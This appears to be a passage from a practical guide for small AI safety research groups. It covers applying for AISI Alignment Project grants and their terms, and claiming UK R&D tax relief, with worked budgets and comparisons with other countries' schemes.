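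### The first round in numbers

AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, published in February 2026, reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60, a success rate of at most 7.5 per cent.

About one in eight applicants got past the expression of interest, but 59 per cent of those shortlisted won a grant. Some 700 applicants therefore did not have to write a full proposal. The research sponsors' review and the eligibility checks, rather than the independent panel, accounted for most of the rejections, each based on about 1,200 words.

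AISI's statements leave it unclear whether it has awarded the fund's full £27m. The fund started with over £15m, and AISI later announced another £12m, of which OpenAI gave £5.6m. In February, AISI described the £27m as available for alignment research, but by August it said it had awarded that sum to over 60 projects. If 60 projects shared £27m, the average grant was £450,000, but if they shared the original £15m, it was £250,000. The published range of grant sizes, £50,000 to £1m, is too wide to show which is right, because 60 such grants could total anything from £3m to £60m.

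Some of the £27m may not be grant money. The fund's backers include Amazon Web Services, which provides computing, and venture capital firms, which expect shares in return. AISI's announcement doesn't break the total down into cash, computing credits and investment. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* describes the two companies' contributions as pledges. It is safest to treat £27m as the size of the fund, as AISI does on the fund's home page, rather than as cash that 60 research groups have received.

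### The five criteria, and what "actionable" means for theory

AISI judged every proposal against five criteria, and a proposal had to pass all of them.

- **Relevance:** the project addresses a well-defined problem in AI alignment or control.
- **Feasibility:** the method, timetable and budget are realistic, and the applicants have thought about what could go wrong.
- **Innovation:** the work goes beyond small improvements to what others have done.
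- **Actionability:** the project has tangible outputs, and the applicants can explain how they will reach people who could use them.
- **Capacity:** the team has the skills and track record to deliver, and its budget is reasonable.

Actionability looks like the hardest of these for theorists. On its website, AISI asked for outputs that could contribute to real-world applications, policy recommendations or the development of safe systems, and wanted applicants to consider what industry or regulators need. A mathematician who expects to produce one theorem could easily conclude that the fund isn't meant for their work.

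AISI's other answers suggest a less demanding standard. AISI had no preference between theoretical and empirical studies, and it accepted research papers as deliverables. Its application guidance also described the outputs more loosely, as clear, tangible and in line with the fund's research priorities. AISI still asked how the findings would reach people who could use them and how the work fitted the needs of industry or regulators. A theorem can meet that standard if the applicants explain who could use it and what those people would do differently.

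Suppose two mathematicians at a small charity are studying debate between AI systems as a method of oversight, and want to know whether the honest side can still win when its opponent has more computing power. They could promise a paper that states how large the difference in computing power can be before the honest side starts to lose. A reviewer could assess that more easily than a promise to "advance the theory of debate". A developer could use the limit when designing an oversight scheme, and an experimental team could test whether real models behave the same way. A proof that the honest side loses even with a small disadvantage would also be useful, because developers would then know not to rely on the scheme. The mathematicians do not need a customer, but they should name the people who would read the result and say how they plan to reach them.

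The projects AISI chose to publicise include some fairly abstract work. The economists Dirk Bergemann at Yale and Stephen Morris at MIT will apply the theory of incentives and information to the control of AI systems. One of their questions is how designers might shape a system's behaviour by choosing what it remembers and forgets. AISI justified the grant by saying the work could give developers and policymakers principled tools.

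Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford start from a training method whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution. They will also run it at a meaningful scale to test whether this predictability lets them steer training towards safer solutions. Adding such an experiment is one way for theorists to meet the criterion, but the economists' grant suggests it is not essential. AISI picked these examples to show the range of its portfolio, so they are weak evidence of how theory did overall.

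### Terms that matter to a small group

DSIT, the government department that AISI belongs to, published a model agreement for the projects it funds. A university has lawyers and a finance office to handle it, but in a charity with two researchers, one of them will probably have to read it. Several of its terms could affect what the group can do.

AISI recommended that projects it funds directly last four to six months, and that projects supported by the fund in general last six to 24 months. Six months is very short for a hard theorem. The mathematicians could aim to prove a special case in that time, or ask for a longer project and hope that another coalition member pays for it.

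AISI covers all eligible costs, but the group must pay any ineligible ones, which is consistent with DSIT's agreement calling the grant only a contribution. The group must also declare any other money it seeks for the same project, and DSIT may refuse to let it accept that money. It needs DSIT's written consent before borrowing in connection with the grant.

**Changing direction.** The group may not change the funded work on its own authority, but DSIT can change the work or the grant amount by giving reasonable written notice. If DSIT thinks progress is unsatisfactory, it can suspend payments, end the grant or demand money back. Theorists often learn after two months that their original conjecture is false, so they would be wise to agree milestones that describe work they control, such as "write up the two-round case, whether the result is positive or negative", instead of promising to prove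 a particular theorem.

**Lobbying.** A grantee may not use the grant to try to influence Parliament, legislation or regulation, but DSIT makes exceptions for research. The grantee can publish and publicise its results, give evidence to a parliamentary committee, answer relevant public consultations and offer independent advice to government. A team that finds a dangerous capability can therefore warn people about it, but it cannot spend the grant on a campaign to ban the model. The restriction doesn't cover donations the grantee receives for other work, so it needs to account for the grant and the donations separately.

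Under AISI's cost guidance, a grant can't be used to petition for additional funding, but DSIT's agreement allows a research grant to pay for developing proposals for future research grants. A small group that must start its next application halfway through its current project should ask its grant manager to confirm in writing that the grant covers time spent on the application.

**Rights over the results.** The group owns what it produces but gives DSIT a permanent, free, worldwide licence to use the results to support other projects. DSIT can pass this licence on to others, and it covers selling products that contain the material. The licence hardly affects the mathematicians, who will publish everything anyway. It could do real harm to the example lab, because DSIT could license a competitor to use part of a product the lab hopes to sell. The agreement defines the licensed material as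 everything the recipient produces during the funding period, though it separately protects material unconnected with the funded work. A company should therefore keep its product code apart from the grant project and keep dated records of who wrote what.

**Commercial work.** DSIT requires that the funded activities are not commercial and do not subsidise the recipient's other business. The ceiling on grants to enterprises also applies. The example lab could use such a grant to run its dangerous-capability test if it published the method, but not to turn the test into a service.

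Either side can end the agreement early without giving a reason, on 30 working days' notice (about six weeks). DSIT will not pay redundancy costs. If a researcher has a three-month notice period, the group could have to pay about half of it from its own funds.

**Reputation and audit.** DSIT can treat the group as in default if one of its employees brings the department into disrepute. It is unclear how broadly this applies, so a safety group that also criticises government policy should ask before signing. The group must also have an independent auditor confirm each year how it spent the grant, and keep its records for seven years. The auditor's fee is an eligible cost, which a small charity could easily forget to include.

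### A budget for two theorists

The two mathematicians apply for six months of funding, the longest period AISI recommends for projects it funds directly. The salaries below are invented and include employer's national insurance and pension contributions, which AISI accepts as staff costs.

| Item | Basis | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Senior researcher | £90,000 a year for six months | £45,000 |
| Junior researcher | £70,000 a year for six months | £35,000 |
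| Software and cloud computing | Small simulations to check results | £2,000 |
| Travel | One workshop and two visits to collaborators | £3,000 |
| Overheads | 20 per cent of £80,000 in staff costs | £16,000 |
| **Total** | | **£101,000** |

The overheads line follows AISI's *The Alignment Project Cost Guidance*, which offers three options. An applicant can claim no overheads, claim a flat 20 per cent of staff costs without further paperwork, or calculate its actual overheads and have AISI review the figure. If the charity's rent, accounts and management cost £26,000 for the six months, the flat rate leaves it £10,000 short, so calculating its actual overheads is probably worthwhile. Only the host organisation can claim overheads, so a collaborator at another small charity would have to cover its own.

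Other funders are a little more generous. ARIA's *Eligible Expenditure Guidance* sets a flat rate of 25 per cent of staff costs plus 5 per cent of everything else, which would give this project £20,250. Horizon Europe generally adds 25 per cent to direct costs, or £21,250 here. The extra £5,000 or so would pay for a part-time bookkeeper for a while, but not a manager.

The mathematicians cannot include a reserve for unexpected costs, a training course, or the cost of registering a new charity and building its website, because AISI lists these as ineligible. The cost guidance allows minor equipment that a team uses mainly for the project, less any resale value at the end, but DSIT's agreement forbids buying assets unless the grant letter specifically allows it. If they need new laptops, they should get the purchase written into the letter.

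AISI's £50,000 minimum also limits how small a project can be. Three months of the same work would cost £50,500, just above the minimum. A single researcher who needs £20,000 to finish a proof would do better with a private funder that makes small grants.

A rough estimate suggests that applying is worth the effort, provided the charity has other money to live on. A week of both researchers' time costs about £3,100. If they spend one week on the expression of interest and have the average applicant's chance of one in 13, their expected grant is about £7,600. The full proposal might take each of them half of a four-week period, which costs about £6,200, but the average chance at that stage is 59 per cent, so the expected grant is about £60,000. The grant will not repay the time spent applying, because DSIT normally excludes liabilities from before the agreement starts. The average chance may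 be a poor guide for two people with an unusual idea or a short publication list.

### Why proposals fail

AISI gave unsuccessful applicants no individual feedback, so its rules are the best guide to why applications fail. The table applies those rules to the mathematicians' project.

| Ground for refusal | How the debate project could fail |
|---|---|
| Eligibility | The charity has not yet registered, or the lead applicant has no employment contract with it. |
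| Financial checks | The charity's accounts suggest that it may not stay solvent during the project. |
| Relevance | The proposal extends a known result in complexity theory, but the applicants never connect it to the oversight of AI. |
| Feasibility | The applicants promise a general theorem in six months, with no special case to fall back on. |
| Innovation | The proof would relax one minor assumption in an existing paper. |
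| Actionability | The plan ends when the paper goes online. |
| Capacity | Neither applicant has published anything related, or the budget includes £20,000 of computing that the proof does not need. |

The eligibility and financial checks are probably hardest for new groups to pass. AISI assessed each applicant's financial viability and would not proceed if it found signs of instability. A new charity funded by a small donation may look unstable even if its researchers are excellent. Applying through a university or an established charity avoids most of this problem, but the host then controls the money.

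Track record is another obstacle for newcomers. AISI accepted applications from teams of one or two people, had no preference for larger teams, and welcomed researchers from fields new to alignment. But when asked about career changers with little research experience, it replied that approval was less likely without evidence of successful work in the field. A mathematician with good papers on a neighbouring subject should explain the connection in the expression of interest, because a sponsor reading hundreds of others may miss it.

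Asking for too little money is a less obvious mistake. AISI said the amount requested would not affect an applicant's chances if the applicant justified it, so the mathematicians gain nothing by leaving out the auditor or halving their overheads.

Rejected applicants could revise a proposal and resubmit it in a later round, but AISI warned that it would reject exact copies at the first check. Applicants turned down at the expression of interest stage have to guess which of the five criteria to work on. Those who were shortlisted have several weeks of comments from a sponsor, which they could use in an application to another funder.

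## Deciding whether safety research qualifies for tax relief

A company can claim a research tax credit without competing for it, but it must show that its work meets a legal definition of research. That definition excludes some projects that a safety funder would support and includes many that no safety funder would consider.

### The UK test

The definition of research and development (R&D) is in guidelines that DSIT issued in March 2023, and HMRC's *CIRD81910* gives the full text. DSIT was a former department by October 2026 (Coe, 2026, *The Budget*), but HMRC still applies its guidelines. Under these, a project is R&D if it seeks an advance in science or technology. The work that qualifies is mainly work that tries to resolve a scientific or technological uncertainty in the way of that advance.

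An advance has to add to knowledge or capability in the whole field, not just the company's own. The guidelines define the field's knowledge and capability as what is public, or what a competent professional could readily deduce from it. This helps independent labs, because their work on a problem still counts even if a large AI company has already solved it and kept the details secret.

An uncertainty exists when a competent professional in the field could not readily work out whether something is possible, or how to do it. HMRC (*CIRD81300*) expects this person to know the relevant principles and the current state of the field, and to have a recognised record of success. An intelligent interest in the subject is not enough, so a lab of recent graduates might need someone more senior. HMRC will normally accept such a person's considered view even if other experts disagree, but not an unsupported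 claim that the project is R&D.

The project does not have to succeed to qualify. A team that spends a year on an interpretability method that turns out to be useless can claim for that year as if the method had worked. The tax rules are more forgiving of failure than DSIT's grant agreement.

### Where the US and Canada require a commercial purpose

The US federal credit, in section 41 of the tax code, has a four-part test, which two KPMG advisers explain in Bloomberg Government's *AI Reshapes Software R&D Tax Credits, Eligibility Landscape* (2026). The research must aim at a new or improved "business component". It must rely on engineering, computer science, or the physical or biological sciences. It must seek information that removes uncertainty about whether the company can make the component, or how to make or design it. The company must also experiment by evaluating one or more alternatives.

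A business component is a product, process, piece of software, technique, formula or invention that the company sells, leases, licenses or uses in its own business. A US company that studies why models deceive people, with no component in mind, would struggle to claim. If it did the same experiments to improve a monitor it planned to sell, the monitor would be the component. The UK definition has no such requirement, and new knowledge can be an advance by itself. A separate UK rule requires the research to relate to a trade, but this is looser because it doesn't tie each experiment to a product.

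In another respect, the US test is easier to meet. Treasury regulations do not require a company to go beyond what skilled professionals in its field already know, so work that is new only to the company can qualify.

Canada's Income Tax Act covers systematic investigation in science or technology by experiment or analysis. It expressly includes basic research with no practical application in view, so a company doesn't have to identify a business component. The spending must still relate to the company's business, which makes Canada's rules closer to the UK's than to those of the US. All three countries exclude research in the social sciences.

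### Six kinds of safety work

The assessments below apply the UK definition of research to typical projects. They are not HMRC rulings, and a company whose project meets the definition must also meet the trading rule to claim relief.

| Work | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability experiments | Usually pass | They seek knowledge of how models work that nobody has published. |
| Training a model to resist manipulation | Doubtful | A new defence can pass, but a known training recipe fails. |
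| Building a new evaluation | Usually passes | How to measure the capability is often an open question. |
| Running an existing evaluation on a new model | Usually fails | The method is known, and the work is routine analysis. |
| A mathematical proof about oversight | Passes | Advances in mathematics have counted as science since April 2023. |
| Policy or economic research | Fails | The guidelines exclude the social sciences. |

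Interpretability is the easiest case to argue. One example of uncertainty in HMRC's *CIRD81960*, which applies the test to software, is a problem that computer scientists are currently writing research papers about. HMRC also warns that work which once qualified may stop qualifying as solutions become available. In this field, a new method can be packaged as free software within a year, and running it on another model is then routine.

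Training a model to resist manipulation is harder to classify. The guidelines exclude "improvements, optimisations and fine-tuning" that do not materially affect the underlying technology. They do not use "fine-tuning" in the AI sense, but the exclusion fits a lot of AI fine-tuning. Suppose the example lab uses a published recipe to train an open model on a list of known attacks, and the model then resists most of them. The lab has a better product, but the work probably does not qualify because any competent team could have done the same. If published defences fail against attackers who adapt, and the lab tries a new training method to stop them, the project probably qualifies whether or not the method works.

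A new evaluation can qualify in two ways, which affect how much the company can claim. It may be R&D in its own right, for instance if nobody knows how to tell whether a model is hiding an ability. Otherwise, research to devise a new testing method can count as a "qualifying indirect activity", meaning work that supports an R&D project without resolving its uncertainty. Under HMRC's *CIRD135000*, companies cannot claim cloud computing or data costs for indirect activities. If the example lab's £200,000 dangerous-capability test included £60,000 of cloud computing, and HMRC accepted the test only as an indirect activity, the lab would lose roughly £16,000 of its credit. Explaining what made the measurement itself uncertain could help the lab show that the test was R&D in its own right.

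Running an existing evaluation on a new model seems not to qualify as R&D, because the guidelines exclude routine analysis of an existing product and HMRC excludes software tests that merely confirm how something performs. A lab could reasonably argue that nobody knows the result in advance, and could point to an example in the guidelines that treats a search for new drug molecules as R&D even if the search method is routine. But the drug company is searching for a new compound, while the lab is only measuring a model that someone else has built. The same evaluation would count if the lab ran it to find out whether its own new defence worked, because the lab would use the result in its research.

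The proof about oversight qualifies because the tax relief now covers pure mathematics, and an attempted proof counts even if it fails. The government announced the extension to pure mathematics in the 2022 Spring Statement, according to ICAEW's *Update to meaning of R and D for tax purposes*, and regulations gave the new guidelines legal force in 2023. They apply to accounting periods that begin on or after 1 April 2023, so a company whose financial year starts in January could first use them for 2024. Before the change, a mathematical advance counted only if it helped to represent the physical world. A theorem about debate between AI systems might have qualified as computer science, but a company no longer has to make that argument.

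### The mismatch with grants

Bergemann and Morris, the economists with an Alignment Project grant, work at American universities and could not claim UK relief, but it would be unclear whether a UK company doing the same research could. Much of this work belongs to mechanism design, the branch of economics that looks for rules under which self-interested participants produce a desired result. The guidelines exclude economics by name but include mathematical advances, whether or not these describe the physical world, and a new theorem in mechanism design is arguably both economics and mathematics.

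The wording of the guidelines doesn't settle which rule takes precedence. A company could argue that it sought a theorem and that the economic interpretation is incidental. HMRC could reply that applying known mathematics to a model of incentives advances economics, not mathematics. HMRC's manual puts a heavier burden of proof on projects near the boundary, so a cautious company would claim only for results that a mathematician or computer scientist would recognise as new in their own field.

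A claim can still include economists' work, because HMRC looks at what people do rather than their job titles. Designing the rewards in an experiment on whether two AI debaters collude could count as part of a computer science project, but turning the results into advice for regulators could not.

AISI asks whether a project addresses a real problem in alignment or control, but eligibility for tax relief does not depend on this. A company that finds a new way to make chatbots more manipulative has as good a claim to relief as one that finds a new way to detect manipulation. Repeated testing of each new model does not qualify, although the public may need it more than another new method.

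### Which costs count

The merged credit and ERIS use the same rules on costs. HMRC lists the permitted categories in *Check what Research and Development (R&D) costs you can claim*, and a company cannot claim for anything else.

| Cost | What the company can include |
|---|---|
| Its own staff | Pay, employer's national insurance and pension contributions, in proportion to time spent on the R&D |
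| Cloud computing and data licences | Costs of direct R&D, for accounting periods that began on or after 1 April 2023 |
| Software and power | The share used for the R&D |
| Unconnected contractors and agency staff | 65 per cent of the payment |
| Contractors working abroad | Normally nothing |
| Rent, land, patents and capital equipment | Nothing |

The example lab's qualifying spending of £750,000 is therefore less than its total spending of £1,000,000, which also covers rent and sales preparation. If the lab bought servers instead of renting computing from a cloud provider, that capital spending would not qualify. Time spent raising money doesn't qualify either, so the lab can't claim for the weeks its researchers spend on a grant application. It can claim for the time they spend writing up the original findings, which qualifies as an indirect activity.

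If the lab pays an unconnected London firm £40,000 to attack its new monitor, it can include £26,000 in its claim. If a Californian firm does the same work in California, the lab can normally include nothing. An exception applies if the research needs conditions that do not exist in the UK and would be wholly unreasonable to replicate there, for example because another country's regulations require the work to be done in that country. Lower costs and a shortage of qualified people do not count as reasons, which is a problem for AI safety because many of its specialists live around San Francisco. The restriction applies to contractors and agency workers, so the lab could still claim for a researcher on its own payroll who works abroad.

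The company must also have paid each cost before claiming it. A lab that leaves a cloud bill unpaid until the credit arrives can't include that bill.

### Describing the research and proving it

Many weak claims describe a product but not the research. In the High Court case BE Studios v Smith Williamson, the judge heard at length about the new functions a software company wanted to build, but found no description of new scientific or technological knowledge. He accepted that an innovative or cutting-edge product was not enough. HMRC also rejects claims that identify the advance only by its field, such as artificial intelligence.

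The example lab should describe its work in statements a caseworker can check, rather than writing that it is building advanced tools to make AI agents trustworthy. Suppose existing monitors read a model's internal activity but work only on the model they were built for. The lab could state that as its baseline, cite the papers that show it, and explain that it tried to build a monitor that works on other models without retraining. It should then say why a competent professional could not readily do this, and what the team tried.

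HMRC expects a clear description of the baseline but does not prescribe how to prove it. In HMRC's *Research and Development (R&D) Communication Forum Minutes* (2026), a questioner asks whether companies should now search the field with a large language model, and officials reply that the competent professional can choose the method. A dated literature review from the start of the project would be hard to dispute later. The lab should also keep experiment logs, timesheets, contracts, and cloud bills that it can match to particular experiments.

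The KPMG advisers suggest recording the alternatives a team considered and why it discarded them, which would also help a UK claim. They also raise the possibility of relabelling bugs in AI-written code as failed experiments, though they acknowledge that the US has no guidance or case law on such coding. Relabelling would probably do little for a UK company, because routine fault fixing is not R&D.

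### Deadlines and inquiries

A company that is claiming for the first time, or has not claimed for three years, must send HMRC a notification form within six months of the end of the period its accounts cover. If it doesn't, HMRC treats the claim as invalid, even if the claim is otherwise sound.

If the example lab's first accounts cover 2026, it has until 30 June 2027 to notify. The claim itself is not due until the end of 2028, so the earlier deadline is easy to overlook. If the founder first hears about the credit in July 2027, the lab has already lost about £200,000. The notification needs little more than contact details, dates, the number of projects and a short overview, and it does not commit the company to claiming. The lab can send it as soon as the accounting year starts and has no good reason to wait.

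For about six weeks in autumn 2024, HMRC published incorrect guidance on which earlier claims excused a company from notifying. *CIRD183000* sets out a concession for companies misled by the mistake, but it applies only within narrow dates.

Companies must submit a more detailed form, the additional information form, to HMRC on or before the day they file their tax return. Otherwise HMRC removes the claim from the return, as ICAEW's *Research and development claims to require a detailed information form* (2023) warned when the rule was new. Since July 2025, HMRC has let companies correct a mistyped tax reference or accounting date on this form, and it plans to do the same for notifications.

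HMRC may then open an inquiry. Its caseworkers test the evidence against the law and the guidelines, and HMRC told the March 2026 forum that it does not present them as competent professionals in any scientific field. For software, they can consult HMRC's computer specialists. A participant put the wait for those specialists at three to four months, and HMRC acknowledged their limited capacity without disputing the figure. HMRC does not plan to send complex cases to sector specialists early because it considers that a disproportionate use of its resources. An outside panel includes AI experts, but it does not see individual cases. A safety lab should therefore assume that the first person to read its claim will be intelligent but unfamiliar with interpretability.

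If the claim is wrong, HMRC can charge a penalty, depending on what the company knew and how it prepared the figures. An inquiry may also look beyond the science. ACCA's *A new approach for R and D investment* describes a 2024 tribunal case in which MW High Tech Projects lost its credit because its accounts showed that it was not a going concern, meaning a business able to carry on for the foreseeable future. A lab with one grant about to end should discuss this with its accountant before the directors sign the accounts.

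### Asking HMRC in advance

Small and medium companies can ask HMRC for its view before they claim. On 18 May 2026, HMRC launched a pilot of targeted advance assurance, which runs until May 2027. A company can make up to two applications, each about one project and one of these questions:

- whether the project meets the definition of R&D
- whether work abroad qualifies
- which company can claim for contracted-out research
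- whether the company is exempt from a cap on the credit linked to its payroll taxes

HMRC aims to process an application for targeted advance assurance within 40 calendar days. The applicant fills in an online form that accepts no attachments, so the case for the project has to fit in the form. If HMRC refuses, the company cannot appeal or ask again, though it may still claim the relief, according to HMRC's *Apply for targeted advance assurance on up to 2 areas*. A company with an open inquiry into its tax return cannot use the service.

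An older service, which covers the whole claim for a company's first three accounting periods, may suit the example lab better. According to ICAEW's *New targeted advance assurance service for R&D launched* (2026), a company can use it only if it has never claimed before, has turnover below £2m and has fewer than 50 employees. The lab meets all three conditions. It could not use both services for the same period or project, so the targeted service makes more sense for a company that already claims and has one doubtful project, such as a new evaluation.

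BDO's *R&D tax relief advance clearances* reports only about 80 applications to the older service in 2023/24 and notes that companies could find the process difficult and did not get full certainty from it. An application still looks worthwhile for a first claim of £200,000. The lab must send its notification and its additional information form even if HMRC grants assurance. It should also compare its work with the original application every few months, because HMRC bases its assurance on the project described there, and safety researchers often end up working on a different one.

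## Calculating a refundable tax credit

If HMRC accepts the example lab's claim in full, the lab can expect £202,275 in cash under ERIS for a year's research. The same spending would bring in more than £320,000 in Australia but only about £36,000 in the US, where the federal credit has a much lower rate and a young company without profits can use it only against payroll taxes.

### Why refundability matters so much

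A profitable company that owes £300,000 in tax and has a credit of £200,000 pays £100,000. The example lab has no sales, so it owes no corporation tax and the same credit saves it nothing this year. The state can either pay the £200,000 to the lab or let the lab carry the credit forward until it has a tax bill.

A credit carried forward is worth much less than a refundable one. Suppose the lab won't owe enough tax to use the credit for ten years. If it discounts future money at 8 per cent a year, the £200,000 is worth about £93,000 today. If the lab has only a one in five chance of making those profits, the expected value falls to about £18,500. One in five may be optimistic for a group that expects to publish most of its work. The credit also provides no cash for salaries in the meantime.

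The UK government raised the cash credit for research-intensive companies because they have difficulty raising capital before they have revenue, according to HMRC's *Enhanced support for Research & Development (R&D) intensive small or medium enterprises* (2023). Hall and Lerner make the same argument about investors. HMRC estimated that up to 23,000 of some 39,000 loss-making small and medium companies would spend a large enough share of their money on research to qualify.

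### The example lab under ERIS

HMRC's *Work out your Research and Development tax relief* sets out the calculation. For the example lab, it goes as follows:

1. The lab starts with its ordinary loss of £1,000,000.
2. It deducts an extra 86 per cent of its £750,000 of qualifying expenditure, which is £645,000. Its loss for tax purposes is now £1,645,000.
3. It works out how much of that loss it may surrender, or give up in return for cash. The limit is 186 per cent of qualifying expenditure, or £1,395,000.
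4. It receives 14.5 per cent of the £1,395,000, which is £202,275.

If *Q* is qualifying expenditure and *L* is the loss before the extra deduction, the credit is 14.5 per cent of the lower of *L* + 0.86*Q* and 1.86*Q*. If *L* is at least as large as *Q*, the credit is 26.97 per cent of *Q*. The company pays no tax on the credit.

These steps assume that the lab is already trading. Because it is still preparing to trade, it makes the written election described earlier, and the law treats it as having a loss of £1,395,000 from the start. The credit is the same. The only difference is that the lab can't deduct the other £250,000 of costs until its trade begins, whereas a trading company would carry them forward as a loss. HMRC's *CIRD121000* describes ERIS as open only to companies with a trade and doesn't mention the exception, so the lab should cite section 1045 of the Corporation Tax Act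 2009 in its claim.

Once the lab is trading, its first £250,000 of annual sales does not change the credit if its costs stay the same. Above that, *L* is smaller than *Q*, and each extra pound of sales reduces the credit by 14.5p. With sales of £600,000, the lab would receive £151,525.

### The intensity condition and the payroll-tax cap

A company can use ERIS only if its research costs are at least 30 per cent of its total spending. The example lab's share is 75 per cent, so its total spending could rise to £2.5m with no change in research costs and it would still qualify. If hiring a sales team pushed its spending above £2.5m, it could normally claim ERIS for one more year, because HMRC allows a year's grace to a company that met the condition and made a valid claim in its previous 12-month period.

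The test also counts spending by connected companies anywhere in the world. If the lab's owners also control an American company that spends £2m a year on consulting and does no research, the two companies together spend £3m. Only 25 per cent of that is research, so the lab fails the test, which it would pass alone.

The other limit caps the credit at £20,000 plus three times the income tax and national insurance that the company accounts for on its employees' pay in the year. If the lab's £550,000 of staff costs consists of six salaries of £77,500 plus employer's national insurance and pensions, those taxes come to roughly £197,000. The cap is then about £612,000, three times the credit.

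The cap matters more to founders who don't pay themselves. Suppose two directors live on savings, draw no salary and spend £200,000 of the company's money on computing. The formula gives a credit of £53,940, but with no payroll taxes the cap is £20,000. HMRC's *CIRD140000* explains that any amount claimed above the cap is invalid under ERIS, while the merged scheme carries the excess forward to the next year. The directors should therefore claim only £20,000 and keep the rest of the loss to set against future profits.

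A company is exempt from the cap if its own employees do most of the work of creating its intellectual property and its payments to connected companies for research work and staff do not exceed 15 per cent of qualifying expenditure. Carrying out R&D counts as creating intellectual property even if the research fails. The two directors do not qualify, because directors count only if they are also employees. Giving them employment contracts and salaries would probably solve the problem, though the salaries would have to be real.

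### The same lab under the merged scheme

Under the merged scheme, the credit is 20 per cent of £750,000, or £150,000. It counts as taxable income, so HMRC withholds notional tax from it even if the company is loss-making. The notional tax is 19 per cent of the credit, or £28,500, and the company can use it to pay corporation tax in later years. The lab would receive £121,500, or 16.2 per cent of its qualifying expenditure. A profitable company that pays the main 25 per cent rate keeps 15 per cent of its expenditure. RandDTax's *HMRC Publishes Guidance on the Merged R&D Tax Scheme* gives the same two net rates.

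A trading lab would use the merged scheme if it made a profit, failed the intensity condition after its one-year grace period, or outgrew the definition of a small or medium company. It can outgrow that definition suddenly if a large AI company buys control of it, because the buyer's staff and turnover then count as well. A lab that is not yet trading cannot use the merged scheme, so it gets nothing if it fails the intensity condition.

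A loss-making lab that qualifies for ERIS may still choose the merged scheme. If its costs stay at £1,000,000, the merged scheme pays more cash once annual sales pass about £807,000. With lower sales, the choice depends on whether the lab expects to make a profit.

A lab that is trading but has made almost no sales would receive £80,775 more under ERIS than under the merged scheme, but it would have to give up more of its losses. It would have £250,000 of losses left under ERIS, compared with £850,000 under the merged scheme, where it would also have £28,500 of notional tax to use later. If it went on to pay tax at 25 per cent, the additional losses and the notional tax would together save it £178,500. Even ignoring the wait, the merged scheme is worth more only if the lab has a better than 45 per cent chance of making enough profit to use them. Few independent safety labs could honestly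 claim a chance that high, so ERIS is the better choice for most of them.

### What Budget 2026 changed

The Budget of 28 October 2026 made no reported change to these rates. Travers Smith's *Tax* (2026) confirms that corporation tax stays at 25 per cent, with 19 per cent for small profits, so the merged scheme's net rates are unchanged. BDO's *How will the 2026 Budget affect your plans?* (2026) and Withers' *Budget 2026* (2026) report changes only to the paperwork for research relief.

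HMRC will stop requiring the notification form on 1 April 2027 and will simplify the additional information form from autumn 2027. BDO gives the April date but doesn't say which accounting periods the change applies to, so a lab whose first accounts cover 2026 should send the notification before then instead of waiting for the June deadline.

The rates could still change in a later Budget. The government included R&D reliefs in a consultation on simplifying corporation tax, which closed on 21 November. According to BDO, it intends to spend the next year refining and testing options with businesses and advisers before developing detailed proposals. A lab can reasonably rely on 14.5 per cent for its current research, but less so for a five-year plan.

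### The same spending in four other countries

The foreign figures below use national rules as of the start of 2026. They treat pounds as the local currency, leave out state and provincial credits, and assume that the lab is a local company whose work meets the local definition of research. The months are estimates, counted from the end of the accounting year, and assume that the company files within about three months and that nobody opens an inquiry.

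| Country and scheme | Calculation | Cash for one year's research | Months until payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, R&D Tax Incentive | 43.5% of £750,000 | £326,250 | 4 to 6 |
| Canada, federal credit | 35% of £750,000 | £262,500 | 5 to 6 |
| Germany, research allowance | 35% of £660,000 | £231,000 | 9 to 12 |
| UK, ERIS | 26.97% of £750,000 | £202,275 | 4 to 6 |
| UK, merged scheme (trading companies only) | 16.2% of £750,000 | £121,500 | 4 to 6 |
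| US, federal credit | 10% of £665,000, but usable only against payroll taxes | About £35,600 a year, from a credit of £66,500 | Starts after about 4, then spread over nearly two years |

Australia pays the most. A company with turnover below A$20m, including its affiliates' turnover, gets a refundable offset equal to its tax rate plus 18.5 percentage points, or 43.5 per cent if it is taxed at 25 per cent. It cannot also deduct the research spending from its income, so, like the lab under ERIS, it gives up most of its losses. The company must register its research with the government within ten months of the end of its financial year.

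**Canada** pays a 35 per cent credit to small private companies under Canadian control. A company can claim its actual overheads or use a simpler method that replaces them with 55 per cent of research salaries. The simpler method would give the lab about £252,000. Claiming actual overheads would give it £262,500, but only if the tax authority accepts that all the computing was directly related to the research.

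In Canada, the credit depends on who owns the company. If American investors bought most of the voting shares, the lab would no longer count as Canadian-controlled. Its credit would fall to 15 per cent, or £112,500, and it would have to carry the credit forward for up to 20 years instead of receiving cash. Many investors in AI safety are American, so it would help a Canadian founder to check this before signing a funding round.

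**Germany** bases its research allowance on wages. For projects that began in 2026 or later, it adds a flat 20 per cent for overheads and other running costs, so the lab's £550,000 of staff costs becomes a base of £660,000. Small and medium companies receive 35 per cent of this base. They first need a certificate that the work is research, and then apply to the tax office, which pays when it next assesses the company's tax. The company also keeps all its losses, so the allowance is worth more to a lab that later becomes profitable than its place in the table reflects.

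EU subsidy rules can bar older German companies that have never made money from receiving the allowance. A company more than three years old may count as an "undertaking in difficulty", and so be ineligible, if its losses have used up over half of its share capital. Raising more share capital can restore eligibility, but a lab that avoids selling shares may not have that option.

### How the US payroll offset works

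The US federal credit for a company like the example lab is 10 per cent of its qualifying research costs. The formula gives 20 per cent of qualifying spending above a base amount, which for a company with no past sales is half of its current qualifying spending. Employer payroll taxes and pension contributions do not qualify. The lab's qualifying costs are therefore £465,000 of salaries plus £200,000 of rented computing, and its credit is £66,500.

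A company without profits normally carries the credit forward for up to 20 years. Since 2016, young firms have been able to use it against payroll taxes instead, and the limit has been $500,000 a year since 2023. To qualify, a firm must have gross receipts below $5m in the current year and must have had none before the five-year period ending with that year. It can make this choice for at most five years.

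The firm makes the election on its annual tax return. From the next calendar quarter, it pays less of the employer's share of two payroll taxes, Social Security at 6.2 per cent of pay and Medicare at 1.45 per cent. It carries any unused credit to the following quarter. The government never pays out the credit in cash, so the firm can save no more than the tax it would have paid.

For the example lab, this limit is much tighter than the $500,000 one. The two taxes on £465,000 of salaries come to about £35,600 a year, so the lab would need nearly two years to use one year's credit. By then it would have earned another £66,500 of credit, and the unused balance would keep growing. The lab saves a little under four per cent of its annual spending, and would need to raise about £167,000 a year more than in the UK. This partly explains why American safety groups rely so heavily on donors and why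 they lose so little by giving up the credit to become non-profits.

### Computing, contractors and staff abroad

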